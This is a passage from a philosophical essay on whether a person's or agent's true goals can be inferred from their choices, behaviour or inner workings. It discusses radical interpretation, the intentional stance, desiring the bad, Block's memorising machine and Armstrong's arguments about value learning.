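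Infante and colleagues concede this, and base their argument on completeness. Hausman himself doesn't think sound reasoning must settle every comparison, so he can't assume it would settle this one. That seems right, but we can still search for true preferences in a more limited way. Suppose the cafeteria also has a stale bun that Joe enjoys less than fruit and knows to be less healthy. If he cares only about health and enjoyment, SuperReasoner will never choose the bun over the fruit, however prominent it is. If Joe chooses the bun, we can call that a mistake without saying anything about cake. Correcting errors can tell us something about what Joe wants even if it doesn't produce a complete utility function.

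Hausman's own proposal is also fairly modest. He treats preferences as evidence of what would benefit people, and denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Correcting people's mistakes is a way to make their preferences more reliable evidence. An economist could accept that without believing in an inner agent who has already ranked every option.

Assuming true preferences can also be defended on practical grounds, since somebody has to choose the patient's treatment. Bleichrodt and his co-authors admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say that assuming them is the best they can do with poor data. Infante and colleagues don't object to this if the doctor is only making the data fit a usable model, which they call regularisation. They compare it to a model of unemployment that gives every worker one home address, even though some people have two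 and others have none. The model may be useful, but it doesn't show where the homeless workers really live. Similarly, a utility function that a researcher obtains by fitting an error model to people's choices may be useful without showing what those people truly prefer.

### Which biases have a benchmark

We can be most confident that someone has made a mistake when the correct answer doesn't depend on how she values things. For example, a coin's chance of landing tails is the same whatever she thinks of it. Infante and colleagues accept a similar example from the energy market, where people often fail to choose the cheapest supplier because the tariffs are complicated. All the suppliers sell the same product, so anyone who pays more when she would rather keep her money has made a mistake. We have to assume that she would rather keep it, but this is much less controversial than any assumption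 about what a keyboard is worth to her.

People's predictions about their own behaviour can also be checked against what they later do. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a diner who bets when hungry that she will choose a main course at a later meal, and bets when full that she will choose a starter. If her choice depends only on how hungry she is at that meal, some of her bets will turn out to be wrong. They also cite an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues asked heroin addicts to value a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had the drug valued the dose less than those who were craving it, although all of them were choosing for the same future situation. This is good evidence that people misjudge cravings they aren't currently feeling, but it doesn't settle how much weight anyone should give to a craving when they have it.

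In other cases we can tell that something irrelevant has affected a choice, but not what the person should have chosen. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students wanted about $7 to give up a coffee mug they had just received, whereas students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3. In another experiment, workers chose snacks for the following week and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon. Neither experiment shows what a mug is worth or whether a worker should have an apple or a Mars bar. The social security experiment is similar, since nothing in it makes $16 a more accurate bid than $56.

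It isn't even clear that the two choices in the Allais paradox involve a mistake, because people disagree about whether they conflict. Savage made both choices when he first saw the problem. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, changed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. His axioms required him to change one of the choices, but it could have been either.

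Ruth's snacks could belong in either group. If she doesn't know that they cause her stomach aches, she has a false belief that someone could correct. If she knows, and correctly predicts how bad tomorrow's ache will feel, her regret is 2 only because we chose to count tomorrow's pain in full.

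## Principles of charity and the limits of intelligible desire

Whether the snack is a mistake for Ruth depends on how much tomorrow's pain ought to matter to her. Several philosophers have argued that we can't find out what she wants before making such judgements, because ascribing beliefs and desires to another person requires assumptions about what it makes sense to believe and to want.

### Starting from the physical facts

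Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, but nothing about his mind or his language. The task, which philosophers call radical interpretation, is to work out from this what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones; he was not proposing a method for real investigators. He assumed that two people physically alike in every way could not differ in what they believe or want. So if all the physical facts leave two interpretations of Karl equally good, nothing else makes one of them correct.

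We can't discover Karl's desires first and his beliefs later. If he carries an umbrella on a cloudless morning, he may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may want shade and expect sun. An interpreter has to ascribe both at once, and needs some principles about how beliefs, desires, evidence and behaviour usually fit together. Lewis lists six, several of which concern language. Two bear directly on Karl's goals:

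- The Rationalization Principle: of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, according to the beliefs and desires that we ascribe to him.
- The Principle of Charity: we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire.

Charity began with the philosopher W. V. Quine as a rule for translators. If a translation has a speaker asserting something obviously absurd, the translator has probably misunderstood a word. Donald Davidson gave charity a much larger role. *A New Approach to Charity* describes his interpreter as starting from the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. Lewis reports that Davidson wanted a theory on which the speaker is consistent, believes what is true and loves what is good, judged by the interpreter's own standards.

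An interpreter who took the principle of charity too literally would credit people with knowledge they couldn't have. Richard Grandy gave an example in 1973. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight. Paul obviously means the man in front of him and is wrong, even though taking him to mean the man in the garden would make his statement true. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, which tells us to assume that the connections between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar to our own as possible. This sometimes means ascribing mistakes that we would have made too.

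Lewis's version of charity is close to Grandy's. Lewis supposes that some common method of reasoning would produce our beliefs from our evidence and Karl's beliefs from his. He also supposes that some common set of basic values would produce our desires from our beliefs and Karl's desires from his. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's upbringing may have given him different tastes, such as a liking for raw eel.

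### Four readings of a commuter

Suppose a commuter runs for her train and catches it. We can interpret her behaviour in at least four ways, and we could extend each interpretation to everything else she does.

| What she wants and believes | Are her aims consistent? | Does she act to get what she wants? | Do her beliefs fit her evidence? | Can we understand the desire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be on time, and thinks running will help | yes | yes | yes | yes |
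| Wants to be late, knows running will prevent it, and runs | yes | no | yes | perhaps |
| Wants to be late, and thinks running will make her late | yes | yes | no | perhaps |
| Wants to make exactly these movements, and nothing else | yes | yes | yes | no |

The negated pair describes the perverse commuter, who runs knowing that running will defeat her aim. Consistency requirements don't exclude her, because reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking. Lewis can still exclude her without asking whether lateness is worth wanting, because his Rationalization Principle requires running to have the highest expected utility of her options, and on this reading it has the lowest.

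The Rationalization Principle can't exclude the muddled commuter, who runs in order to be late. If we swap lateness and punctuality in all her beliefs and desires, her behaviour makes sense to her. Chalmers points out in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that we can always shuffle the contents of beliefs and desires together like this and still have an agent who chooses suitable means to her ends. Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could say that she takes it for a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud. To reject this interpretation, we have to assume that people generally believe what their senses give them reason to believe.

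If we interpret the commuter as wanting only to make certain movements, her case is like that of the broken vacuum cleaner. She has no false beliefs and always gets what she wants. The only objection to this interpretation is that nobody wants only to make certain movements.

Pautz calls the two sorts of demand here structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, for example whether she takes the means to her ends. Substantive rationality concerns whether she responds to the reasons she has. The perverse commuter meets the structural demand for consistent aims but fails the demand to take the means to her ends. Davidson's requirement that she be a lover of the good also counts against her, but only weakly, since someone with a dull meeting at nine may well want to be late. Grandy's principle counts against her more strongly because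 it covers the connection between desire and action. We dawdle when we want to be late, so we should expect her to dawdle too.

Armstrong and Mindermann would say that all these principles are normative assumptions, and that none of them comes from watching commuters. Lewis, by contrast, thought that common-sense psychology defines belief and desire in roughly the way a scientific theory defines its technical terms. A person's desires are whichever of her states come close enough to playing the role that common-sense psychology gives to desires, and part of that role is that people tend to act on them. On this view, we discover empirically that human beings have such states, but it is part of the definition of desires that they lead people towards what they desire. If Lewis is right, someone who claims that all human beings always want to fail and never manage to is probably using "want"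 for what everyone else calls aversion.

This is a good reply to the wholesale reversal of human goals, and it doesn't require people to be perfectly rational. According to Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis took common sense to be a theory of "near-enough rationality", which leaves room for error. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he complained that he had stated the problem too individualistically. Karl might want fame even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire, because he is in the state that typically makes other people seek fame.

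On Lewis's later view, Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy man can want happiness and always choose misery, so long as he is in the state that leads most people to pursue happiness. A whole species of such people is impossible, since nothing would then make that state a desire for happiness. So Lewis can allow an anti-rational agent as an exception among normal ones. Whether different people share any such state depends on what goes on inside them.

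### Natural contents

Lewis returned to the problem in 1983, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Elliott sets out the simplified model Lewis used there. P gives the probabilities Karl would start from before receiving any evidence, and U gives the value he places on each way the world might be. The pair fits Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would do something with the highest expected value, calculated from U and P updated on that evidence. Fit therefore depends on all his dispositions, not just his history. In Elliott's example, Karl may fear clowns because he would run away from a red nose and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town.

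Lewis acknowledged that many pairs will fit even all these dispositions equally well, so he added limits on what an interpreter may ascribe. One of them favours natural contents over gerrymandered ones. Philosophers call an emerald "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we shouldn't interpret Karl as expecting the rest to be grue. Nor should we interpret him as wanting to live for an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday, and to have a long life if he was born on any other day.

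Naturalness is a good reason to reject the commuter who wants only to make certain movements, because the content of her desire is a huge list of items with nothing in common. It gives no reason to reject the perverse commuter, since lateness is as natural a property as punctuality, and pain is as natural as pleasure. When Lewis discussed the limits of desire in 1994, he listed basic desires separately from gerrymandered contents. His example of a basic desire was a craving for a saucer of mud, which is not a gerrymandered content.

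### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, treated interpretation as a way of making predictions. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its physics, or more easily by assuming that it works as designed. For people, animals and chess computers, we often do better with what he called the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, ascribe the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

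His interpreter begins with familiar basic desires, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. If someone asks why you went to the dentist and you answer that your tooth hurt, they normally don't ask anything more. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation. People can also acquire very specific desires by talking. You can say that you want a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but nobody could tell that from your behaviour alone.

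Dennett's method excludes the perverse reading at the first step, where we decide to treat the agent as rational. But he justified that step by its success in prediction, and we can predict just as well with the perverse reading. For instance, Dennett says a chess computer won't take your knight because it sees that it would lose its rook and doesn't want to. We would make the same prediction if we thought it wanted to lose its rook and always chose the worst way of going about it.

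Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, considers two observers who see different patterns in the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and puts up with many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, and makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. If they bet on what comes next, both may get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling either of them wrong. As Wallace summarises the view, beliefs are patterns in a system's behavioural dispositions, and are real because of how much they help to predict and explain.

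Dennett's most striking example is a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The player would take up about ten trillion cells, but anybody who recognised it as a chess player could ignore the cells and predict its next move from the position on the board. This is an excellent reason to say that the pattern is really there, but it supports "wants to win" and "wants to lose, perversely" equally. If Jones used one of these interpretations and Brown the other, they would place identical bets and do the same amount of work, so it would be harder to choose between them than between Dennett's original pair. Dennett has said that no deeper fact would decide between two interpretations that did equally well, though he thought such rivals most improbable. Yet we can always construct one by negating both the agent's desires and its rationality.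 He might answer that this isn't a genuine rival because it identifies no new pattern. That seems right to me, but then predictive success shows only that there is a pattern, and we need the rule about treating agents as rational to decide whether the player wants to win or to lose.

### Wanting a saucer of mud

Lewis took the saucer of mud from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants one. When we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. If we took him seriously, we would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud symbolises something, delights him, or gives him something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, we no longer understand in what sense he wants it. Anscombe concluded that whoever wants something must see it as good in some respect. Philosophers call this old idea the guise of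 the good.

If she is right, utility functions have a substantive but loose limit. It applies only to what a person wants for its own sake, so Karl may want mud for his roses. It also allows most single reversals. A commuter may dread her office, and a father may want to lose at chess to his daughter. Even the nurse who wants people to stay ill could be a malicious woman of a recognisable type, though malice would not explain why she has spent forty years making them better. The limit becomes serious only when we negate the whole utility function. The negated Ruth enjoys her stomach aches, and presumably also wants to be cold, bored, lonely and afraid, with no further reason for any of it.

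Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* seems to be a counterexample, since he says "Evil be thou my good", but Anscombe thought that even he was intelligible. Asked what is good about evil, he might answer that obeying the good is slavish and that rejecting it keeps his will free. David Velleman objected in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that this makes Satan too nice, because a Satan who pursues evil because he thinks it good is trying to do the right thing and is mistaken about what it is. Velleman's Satan wants evil because it is evil. Michael Stocker gave more ordinary cases in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). People who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want to do harm for its own sake, sometimes to themselves. People who are exhausted or in despair can see that something would be good without wanting it at all.

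Stocker's cases are convincing, and they count against any interpreter who refuses to ascribe a desire for something bad. They don't support the perverse reading of human behaviour in general. A jealous man who wants to wreck a marriage, and does so by suitable means, is a competent agent with a nasty goal. We could call him anti-rational only if his utility function recorded what he thinks good rather than what he wants, since he would then be choosing the option he ranks lowest, at least briefly. Stocker argued that a person's desires and evaluations can differ, so whether desiring the bad is a small case of anti-rationality depends on which of the two utility measures.

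### Mistakes that charity might hide

An interpreter who looks for sense in everything may find sense that isn't there. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) raises this objection to the assumption that a system with beliefs must be rational. In one of his examples, a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter. The obvious explanation is that he subtracted wrong. But nobody ought to believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, so an interpreter who ascribes only the beliefs a person ought to have cannot give this explanation. Psychologists' experiments on reasoning provide many similar cases, which we could not describe if we explained every error away.

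Dennett had a partial answer. His interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require. But *True Believers* sets aside the especially difficult problems that irrationality raises, and those are the ones that matter for Ruth. Grandy and Lewis are better placed because they allow us to ascribe errors that we might have made ourselves, such as miscounting change. Stich's objection is therefore strong against charity in its crude form and weaker against the principle of humanity. However, the principle of humanity requires the interpreter to know which mistakes people make, which takes the sort of error model that Christiano thought would be hard to write down.

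McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, gives another argument against charity. If interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world could not arise, which McGinn thinks is absurd. We could argue similarly about desire. If interpretation guaranteed that people mostly pursue what they want, nobody could coherently worry that he had spent his life pursuing the opposite. Yet people do seem to worry about this, and Rubinstein and Salant's story of the unhappy man is easy to understand.

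### A stance taken for a purpose

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong draws a more radical conclusion, that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose was to predict behaviour. Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and he argues that an interpretation can be ideal for one purpose and useless for the other. He imagines a superintelligent machine that could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and he says that the machine "would not be wrong".

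Understanding what people want usually helps us predict what they will do, so we rarely notice that these are two different purposes. Armstrong suggests that this overlap has an evolutionary origin. Our goals, our sense of our own rationality and our ability to anticipate other people evolved together, apparently because it was easier for the same mechanisms to evolve for all three. There would be no reason for a machine with a different history to combine them.

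In his example of removing clickbait, programmers choose some clickbait posts, train a program to recognise how people engage with them, label the new posts it finds, retrain it and check the results. They would follow the same steps to build a program that recognises dogs, but a dog has a fairly objective definition, and the programmers' choices bring the program closer to it. Whether a post is clickbait depends on whether its readers would ultimately want to see it. So each time the programmers label a post, or fix what looks like a bug, they add some of their own assumptions about what people want.

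Armstrong thinks the programmers are entitled to do this. Evolution gave humans very similar assumptions about one another, so the programmers' labels will mostly match what users would say. A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* says juries work for the same reason, since written law only approximates what people think and courts therefore ask some people directly. But Armstrong expects the shared assumptions to give bad results in unfamiliar situations and need patching, because they are a collection of evolutionary makeshifts and not a single natural category. He also thinks programmers and users may disagree, and that programmers who believe they are just recognising clickbait, as they would a dog, won't look out for disagreement.

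Lewis also thought that interpretation depends on assumptions that everybody shares, which he called platitudes. He held that they fix what the word "desire" means, so an interpreter who ignores them is no longer talking about desire. Armstrong instead treats them as a fact about the interpreter. I think Lewis is right about the sign of a desire, since it is hard to see what else we could mean by the word. But a programmer can't work out from the meaning of "desire" whether a click was a lapse, and Armstrong is surely right that somebody has to decide.

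Veedrac compared preferences to temperature to argue that Armstrong had confused choices about a model with facts about what the model describes. Lewis had made the same comparison in a 1977 letter, which Elliott cites. Lewis thought that we index mental states with contents much as we index temperatures with numbers, and that more than one index will work, though what the index tracks is real.

Veedrac suggested that an outside observer who fully understood conscious experience would surely agree that people like some things more than others. If so, a programmer who tells a machine that misery is bad is giving it information that it could in principle have learned by studying experience. An arbitrary assumption could not be learned this way. Armstrong had already denied that a generic outsider would see any particular preferences in us, and said it was enough that we have them by our own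 judgment.

If conscious feeling corresponds to heat, as Veedrac thought, the argument applies quite well to pleasure and misery. It is much less useful for deciding whether someone really wanted to read about a celebrity's divorce, since she may have enjoyed it and wished she hadn't.

### Interpretationism since Williams

Interpretationism is the view that a person has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation assigns to her. J. Robert G. Williams has given the most developed recent version. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), a summary of his book of the same name, builds it in three layers. The first is the contents of perceptions and intentions, which depend on their biological functions. For example, a visual state represents something round if its function is to respond to round things. The second layer is beliefs and desires, and the correct interpretation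 of them is the one that makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and does. The third is the meanings of public language.

Williams openly adds to the physical facts a set of facts about which beliefs and actions would be justified. He thereby concedes a good deal to Armstrong and Mindermann, who said that the physical facts about behaviour would never be enough. But they spoke of adding assumptions rather than facts. If there are facts about justification, an interpreter can be wrong about them, and two interpreters with different assumptions can't both be right.

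Williams's account would help with an objection that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. What counts as a charitable interpretation seems to depend on the interpreter's values, because three interpreters with different values would each find Karl, the person being interpreted, reasonable in a different way. On Williams's account, the interpreters' values don't matter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that decision theory can't rescue radical interpretation. Its existing theorems leave the interpreter with several interpretations, don't apply to ordinary people, or require information that the physical facts don't provide. For instance, anyone who knows that Karl prefers tea to coffee already knows something about his mind. Elliott thinks this kind of criticism doesn't apply to Lewis, whose theory did not rest on those theorems.

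Philosophers still disagree about how far interpretation depends on substantive rationality. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, uses it to reject twisted interpretations, in which a person's concepts stand for bizarre properties but the oddities cancel out. He argues that these interpretations make her less responsive to reasons, because bizarre properties don't explain anything. Chalmers thinks that Williams could reject them without appealing to substantive rationality. If a perception of a tomato already represents a tomato, a belief that Sally forms by trusting her eyes can inherit the same content, and the explanation doesn't need to mention mud.

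Chalmers supports his doubts by comparing how easily we can imagine different agents. We have no trouble imagining completely amoral people, and only a little imagining people who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who reasons backwards about means and ends. He takes this as evidence that choosing suitable means is central to having beliefs and desires, while morality may have nothing to do with it. An anti-rational agent is the kind he finds hard to imagine. We can easily picture its behaviour, which is that of a competent agent with the opposite goal. But it is hard to picture what would make the agent perverse instead, unless we add something like the unhappy man's feelings.

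Pautz gives feelings a place in the theory. Someone in terrible pain tends to want it to stop, and he thinks this is more than a coincidence. Pain gives a person a reason to want it to stop, and the best interpretation ascribes desires that match her reasons, unless her behaviour counts against it. The unhappy man's behaviour does count against it. If we say that he wants happiness, his desire is reasonable but he always acts against it. If we say that he wants misery, he acts sensibly on a desire that he has every reason not to have. The instruction to choose the most rational interpretation doesn't specify how to weigh these two kinds of irrationality.

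## Whether the inside of the agent settles its goals

The unhappy man's behaviour doesn't settle whether he wants happiness or misery, but something inside him might, such as a brain state or a feeling. Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on imaginary creatures whose mental states don't match their behaviour.

### A conversation from a list

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block turns the test into a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He says "capacity" because people who are paralysed, or who choose to act stupid, are still intelligent.

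He then describes a machine that meets the definition. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

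Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it. He excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were quite different from ours.

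Block's memorising machine could hardly exist. He considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would give 10^1500 conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends such tests by arguing that no memorising machine could pass one. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If we amend the definition to exclude machines that need such enormous lists, we add a condition about inner processes and so concede his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That argument requires a flaw in the machine's conversation, but Block stipulates that all its replies are sensible.

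Block's subject is intelligence, but his example also bears on goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha loves tea, so the machine types that it would love a cup. Nothing inside the machine corresponds to a liking for tea that affects what it types. It is a physical version of the planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. Looking inside therefore lets us distinguish someone who has goals from a list of what she would say. But it doesn't yet let us distinguish an Aunt Bertha who loves tea from one who hates it and perversely asks for it, since both would have complex inner workings.

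### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued against the view that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. He compared pain to polio. After doctors discovered the polio virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio, because the virus was absent. Putnam argued that pain, too, is what normally causes wincing and groaning, not the behaviour itself.

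He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who suppress every sign of pain because they think it important to do so. They will still say, in a pleasant voice, that they are in agony. After millions of years, their children share this attitude from birth, so not even babies wince. The "super-super-spartans" go further and pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nobody else could tell.

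The example shows that no particular kind of behaviour is necessary for pain. A dispositionalist, who holds that mental states are dispositions, can answer that the super-super-spartan is disposed to scream but his fear of disgrace hides the disposition. He would scream if he stopped caring about disgrace. Block notes that conditions of this kind refer to the agent's internal states, which a strict behaviourist may be unwilling to allow.

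Putnam describes a super-spartan who converts to our way of life and starts to wince, but says his pains are no worse than before. His report is a good reason to think the conversion revealed an old disposition instead of creating a new one. Super-super-spartans make no such reports. One who secretly enjoyed pain, and thought enjoying it was disgraceful, would behave exactly like one who hated it.

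Behaviourists might complain that nobody could test such a story. Putnam replies by imagining that scientists detect "V-waves" from human brains and find a simple code that turns them into the person's unspoken thoughts. When they apply the code to super-super-spartans, they get coherent English sentences about pain, which could hardly happen by chance. But then they detect "W-waves", which only the super-super-spartans emit, and these decode into gloating about having fooled us with the V-waves.

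Putnam argues that we have to interpret inner signals too, and that we should do so as we interpret other scientific evidence, by asking which explanation is simplest and best fits what we know. This convincingly answers someone who invents conspiracies. However, a code that swapped "agony" and "bliss" would be just as simple. We can reject it only because it misidentifies ordinary people's thoughts, which we know because they tell us.

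### Desires without limbs

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have no behaviour to interpret. His Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the ground. They have thoughts, feelings and desires and are deeply interested in the local weather, but they can't act and have no disposition to act.

All Weather Watchers therefore have the same policy, even if one wants rain and another wants sun. Neither has any alternatives, so the result it gets is the best it could get, and its regret is zero whatever it wants. If such creatures are possible, two agents can have opposite goals but the same policy and regret.

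One reply is that a Weather Watcher would do something about the weather if it were able to. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if we allow such broad conditions, it will always make sense to say that someone with a desire has a matching disposition. This protects the claim from counterexamples but makes it uninformative. Ashwell (2014) is more hopeful for the dispositionalist, and suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the standard objections.

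Owens (2014) avoids the problem by counting dispositions to think and feel as well as dispositions to act. A Weather Watcher that longs for sun is disposed to cheer up when the clouds part, and a super-super-spartan is disposed to think that his pain is intolerable. This seems the best reply, but it gives up the idea that what an agent would do determines what it wants, because two agents can share every disposition to act and still differ in their dispositions to feel.

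### What makes a state a desire

Philosophers disagree about which of these dispositions matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that dispositions to act are the ones that matter. In Michael Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. If we already know the agent's beliefs, this definition determines whether a desire is for an outcome or against it. A commuter who runs because she thinks it will get her to work on time by definition wants to be on time.

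Dennis Stampe objected to Smith's theory with the example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose belief makes him serve that way. The theory seems to imply that he wants to double-fault, when in fact he dreads it and his dread makes it happen. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this result with a variant on which desires have the biological function of producing actions, whether or not they succeed, and a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing one.

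Strawson's theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. Timothy Schroeder bases desire on learning instead. The brain's reward system releases dopamine and strengthens some habits over others, and Schroeder holds that you desire something if your brain uses representations of it to drive this kind of learning. Carolyn Morillo had argued that activity in the reward system is pleasure, but Schroeder thinks it only causes pleasure. Rats without a working reward system can apparently still enjoy tastes, which supports his view. On his theory, a creature could desire sunny days without being able to move or feel anything.

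These theories give different verdicts on the cases we have met:

| Case | Action (Smith) | Pleasure (Strawson) | Learning (Schroeder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher that would enjoy sun | has no desire | wants sun | wants sun if sun acts as a reward in its learning |
| Unhappy man | wants misery, if he foresees it | wants happiness | wants whichever acts as a reward in his learning |
| Nervous tennis player | wants to double-fault | wants a good serve | probably wants a good serve |
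| Chess program that neither feels nor learns | wants to win, if it has beliefs | has no desire | has no desire |

Other philosophers count a state as a desire if it has enough of the features that desires usually have, so they don't have to choose between action, pleasure and learning. This works well for someone who seeks tea, enjoys it and keeps thinking about it. It is little help with the unhappy man, because some of those features suggest that he wants happiness and others suggest that he wants misery.

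### Knowing the whole algorithm

Even if we could read an agent's entire program, we might not find a goal in it. Armstrong made this point in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* with a machine that presses its left button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses its right button. Suppose it runs for ten turns and somebody flips the switch after six. The machine scores 6 out of 10 if its goal is to press the left button, 4 if its goal is to press the right button, and 10 if the switch changes its goal from left to right. We know the complete algorithm, but no part of it is labelled as the goal.

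A commenter replied that reward functions apply to agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the action with the highest reward, which this machine doesn't do. Another preferred the example of a thermostat, which stores a target temperature and behaves differently in the same room if we turn the dial. These replies are reasonable, and they suggest that the button-pressing machine has no goal.

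The problem remains even when a program does predict and choose. The second commenter had imagined chess programs that care about keeping their bishops as well as winning. Armstrong asked how we would know that such a program wanted to keep its bishops. It might only want to win, but have a badly written scoring function that overvalues bishops. We could read every number in the program and still not know whether the extra value was part of its goal or a mistake in how it pursued that goal.

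Armstrong later distinguished several kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can put it in any situation and see what it does, so we can learn its policy. With white-box access, we can also follow its algorithm step by step, as if we had its source code with every name replaced by a random string. With structured white-box access, we know which parts are its beliefs, which are its preferences and which select its actions.

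Several algorithms can produce the same policy, and even a single algorithm can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose two modules take in information and pass their results to a third, which selects an action. We could call one of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing the algorithm. We could even treat both as simply passing information along and count the rest of the program as the action selector, which would leave the agent with no meaningful preferences. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to the algorithm but not to the labels.

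We can reject some labels if we make further assumptions about what preferences are like. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every observation probably doesn't contain preferences. One critic of Armstrong added that good labels can make an agent easier to describe. If we describe two hockey teams' tactics separately from which goal each team is attacking, we don't have to describe the tactics again when the teams change ends.

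This is a good reason to expect that we could find something like a goal inside many agents. But it doesn't help us determine the goal's sign, because a list of things to seek and a list of things to avoid could change equally slowly and be equally useful in a short description.

### Loose wires

A desire may also have no effect on behaviour. Christiano's version of the inference problem assumed that we know a person's complete policy. A commenter objected that this might not be enough, because people can have "loose wires" between their desires and their actions. An agent could have two desires, X and Y, inside an unfeeling shell that lets through any action that serves X but blocks every action that serves Y. Nobody could learn about Y from this agent's policy. The commenter thought that people might be like this, since we have filters that stop us from acting on some desires or even talking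 about them. An observer might have to learn about those desires from the structure of the brain.

Another commenter asked why we should treat Y as a real goal instead of a pretence, and how we could find out by inspecting the brain without changing anything. This is a fair question if the agent merely says that it wants Y, but it is easier to answer if Y differs from X only in lacking the last connection to the agent's muscles. If both direct the agent's attention and make it feel pleased when things go well, it would be odd to call X a desire and Y a pretence because of that one connection.

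The commenter's agent resembles the rational agent in a psychological shell that Infante and colleagues rejected, but they objected to the assumption that a complete and consistent set of preferences underlies people's choices. A loose wire requires only one desire that doesn't reach behaviour, and whether anyone has such a desire is a question about their brain.

Reconnecting the wire doesn't settle what the agent wants, because a repairer could connect it in two ways. Suppose we give a Weather Watcher a machine that controls the clouds, and connect the machine to the part of its brain that responds to rain. We could make strong activity in that part bring either more rain or less. To choose the connection that gives the creature what it wants, we would already need to know whether the activity was longing for rain or dread of it.

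### Changing the inner variable

Scientists often find out what a part does by changing it. Suppose a wheeled robot is in a room with a lamp, and its behaviour depends on a number w that we can change. One engineer labels w "liking for light" and assumes the robot is competent, while another labels it "dislike of light" and assumes the robot is perverse.

| Value of w | What the robot does | First engineer | Second engineer |
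|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives to the lamp | likes light and seeks it | dislikes light and seeks it |
| 0 | stays where it is | doesn't care | doesn't care |
| −1 | drives away | dislikes light and avoids it | likes light and avoids it |

The engineers predict the same result from every change to w, because the second engineer reverses the sign of whatever we put in as well as what we took out, and the two signs cancel as before. If we replace the reward function R with R′, both engineers expect the policy p(R′). If we replace the planner p with q, both expect q(R). No change of goal or planner would therefore produce a result that favoured (p, R) over (−p, −R).

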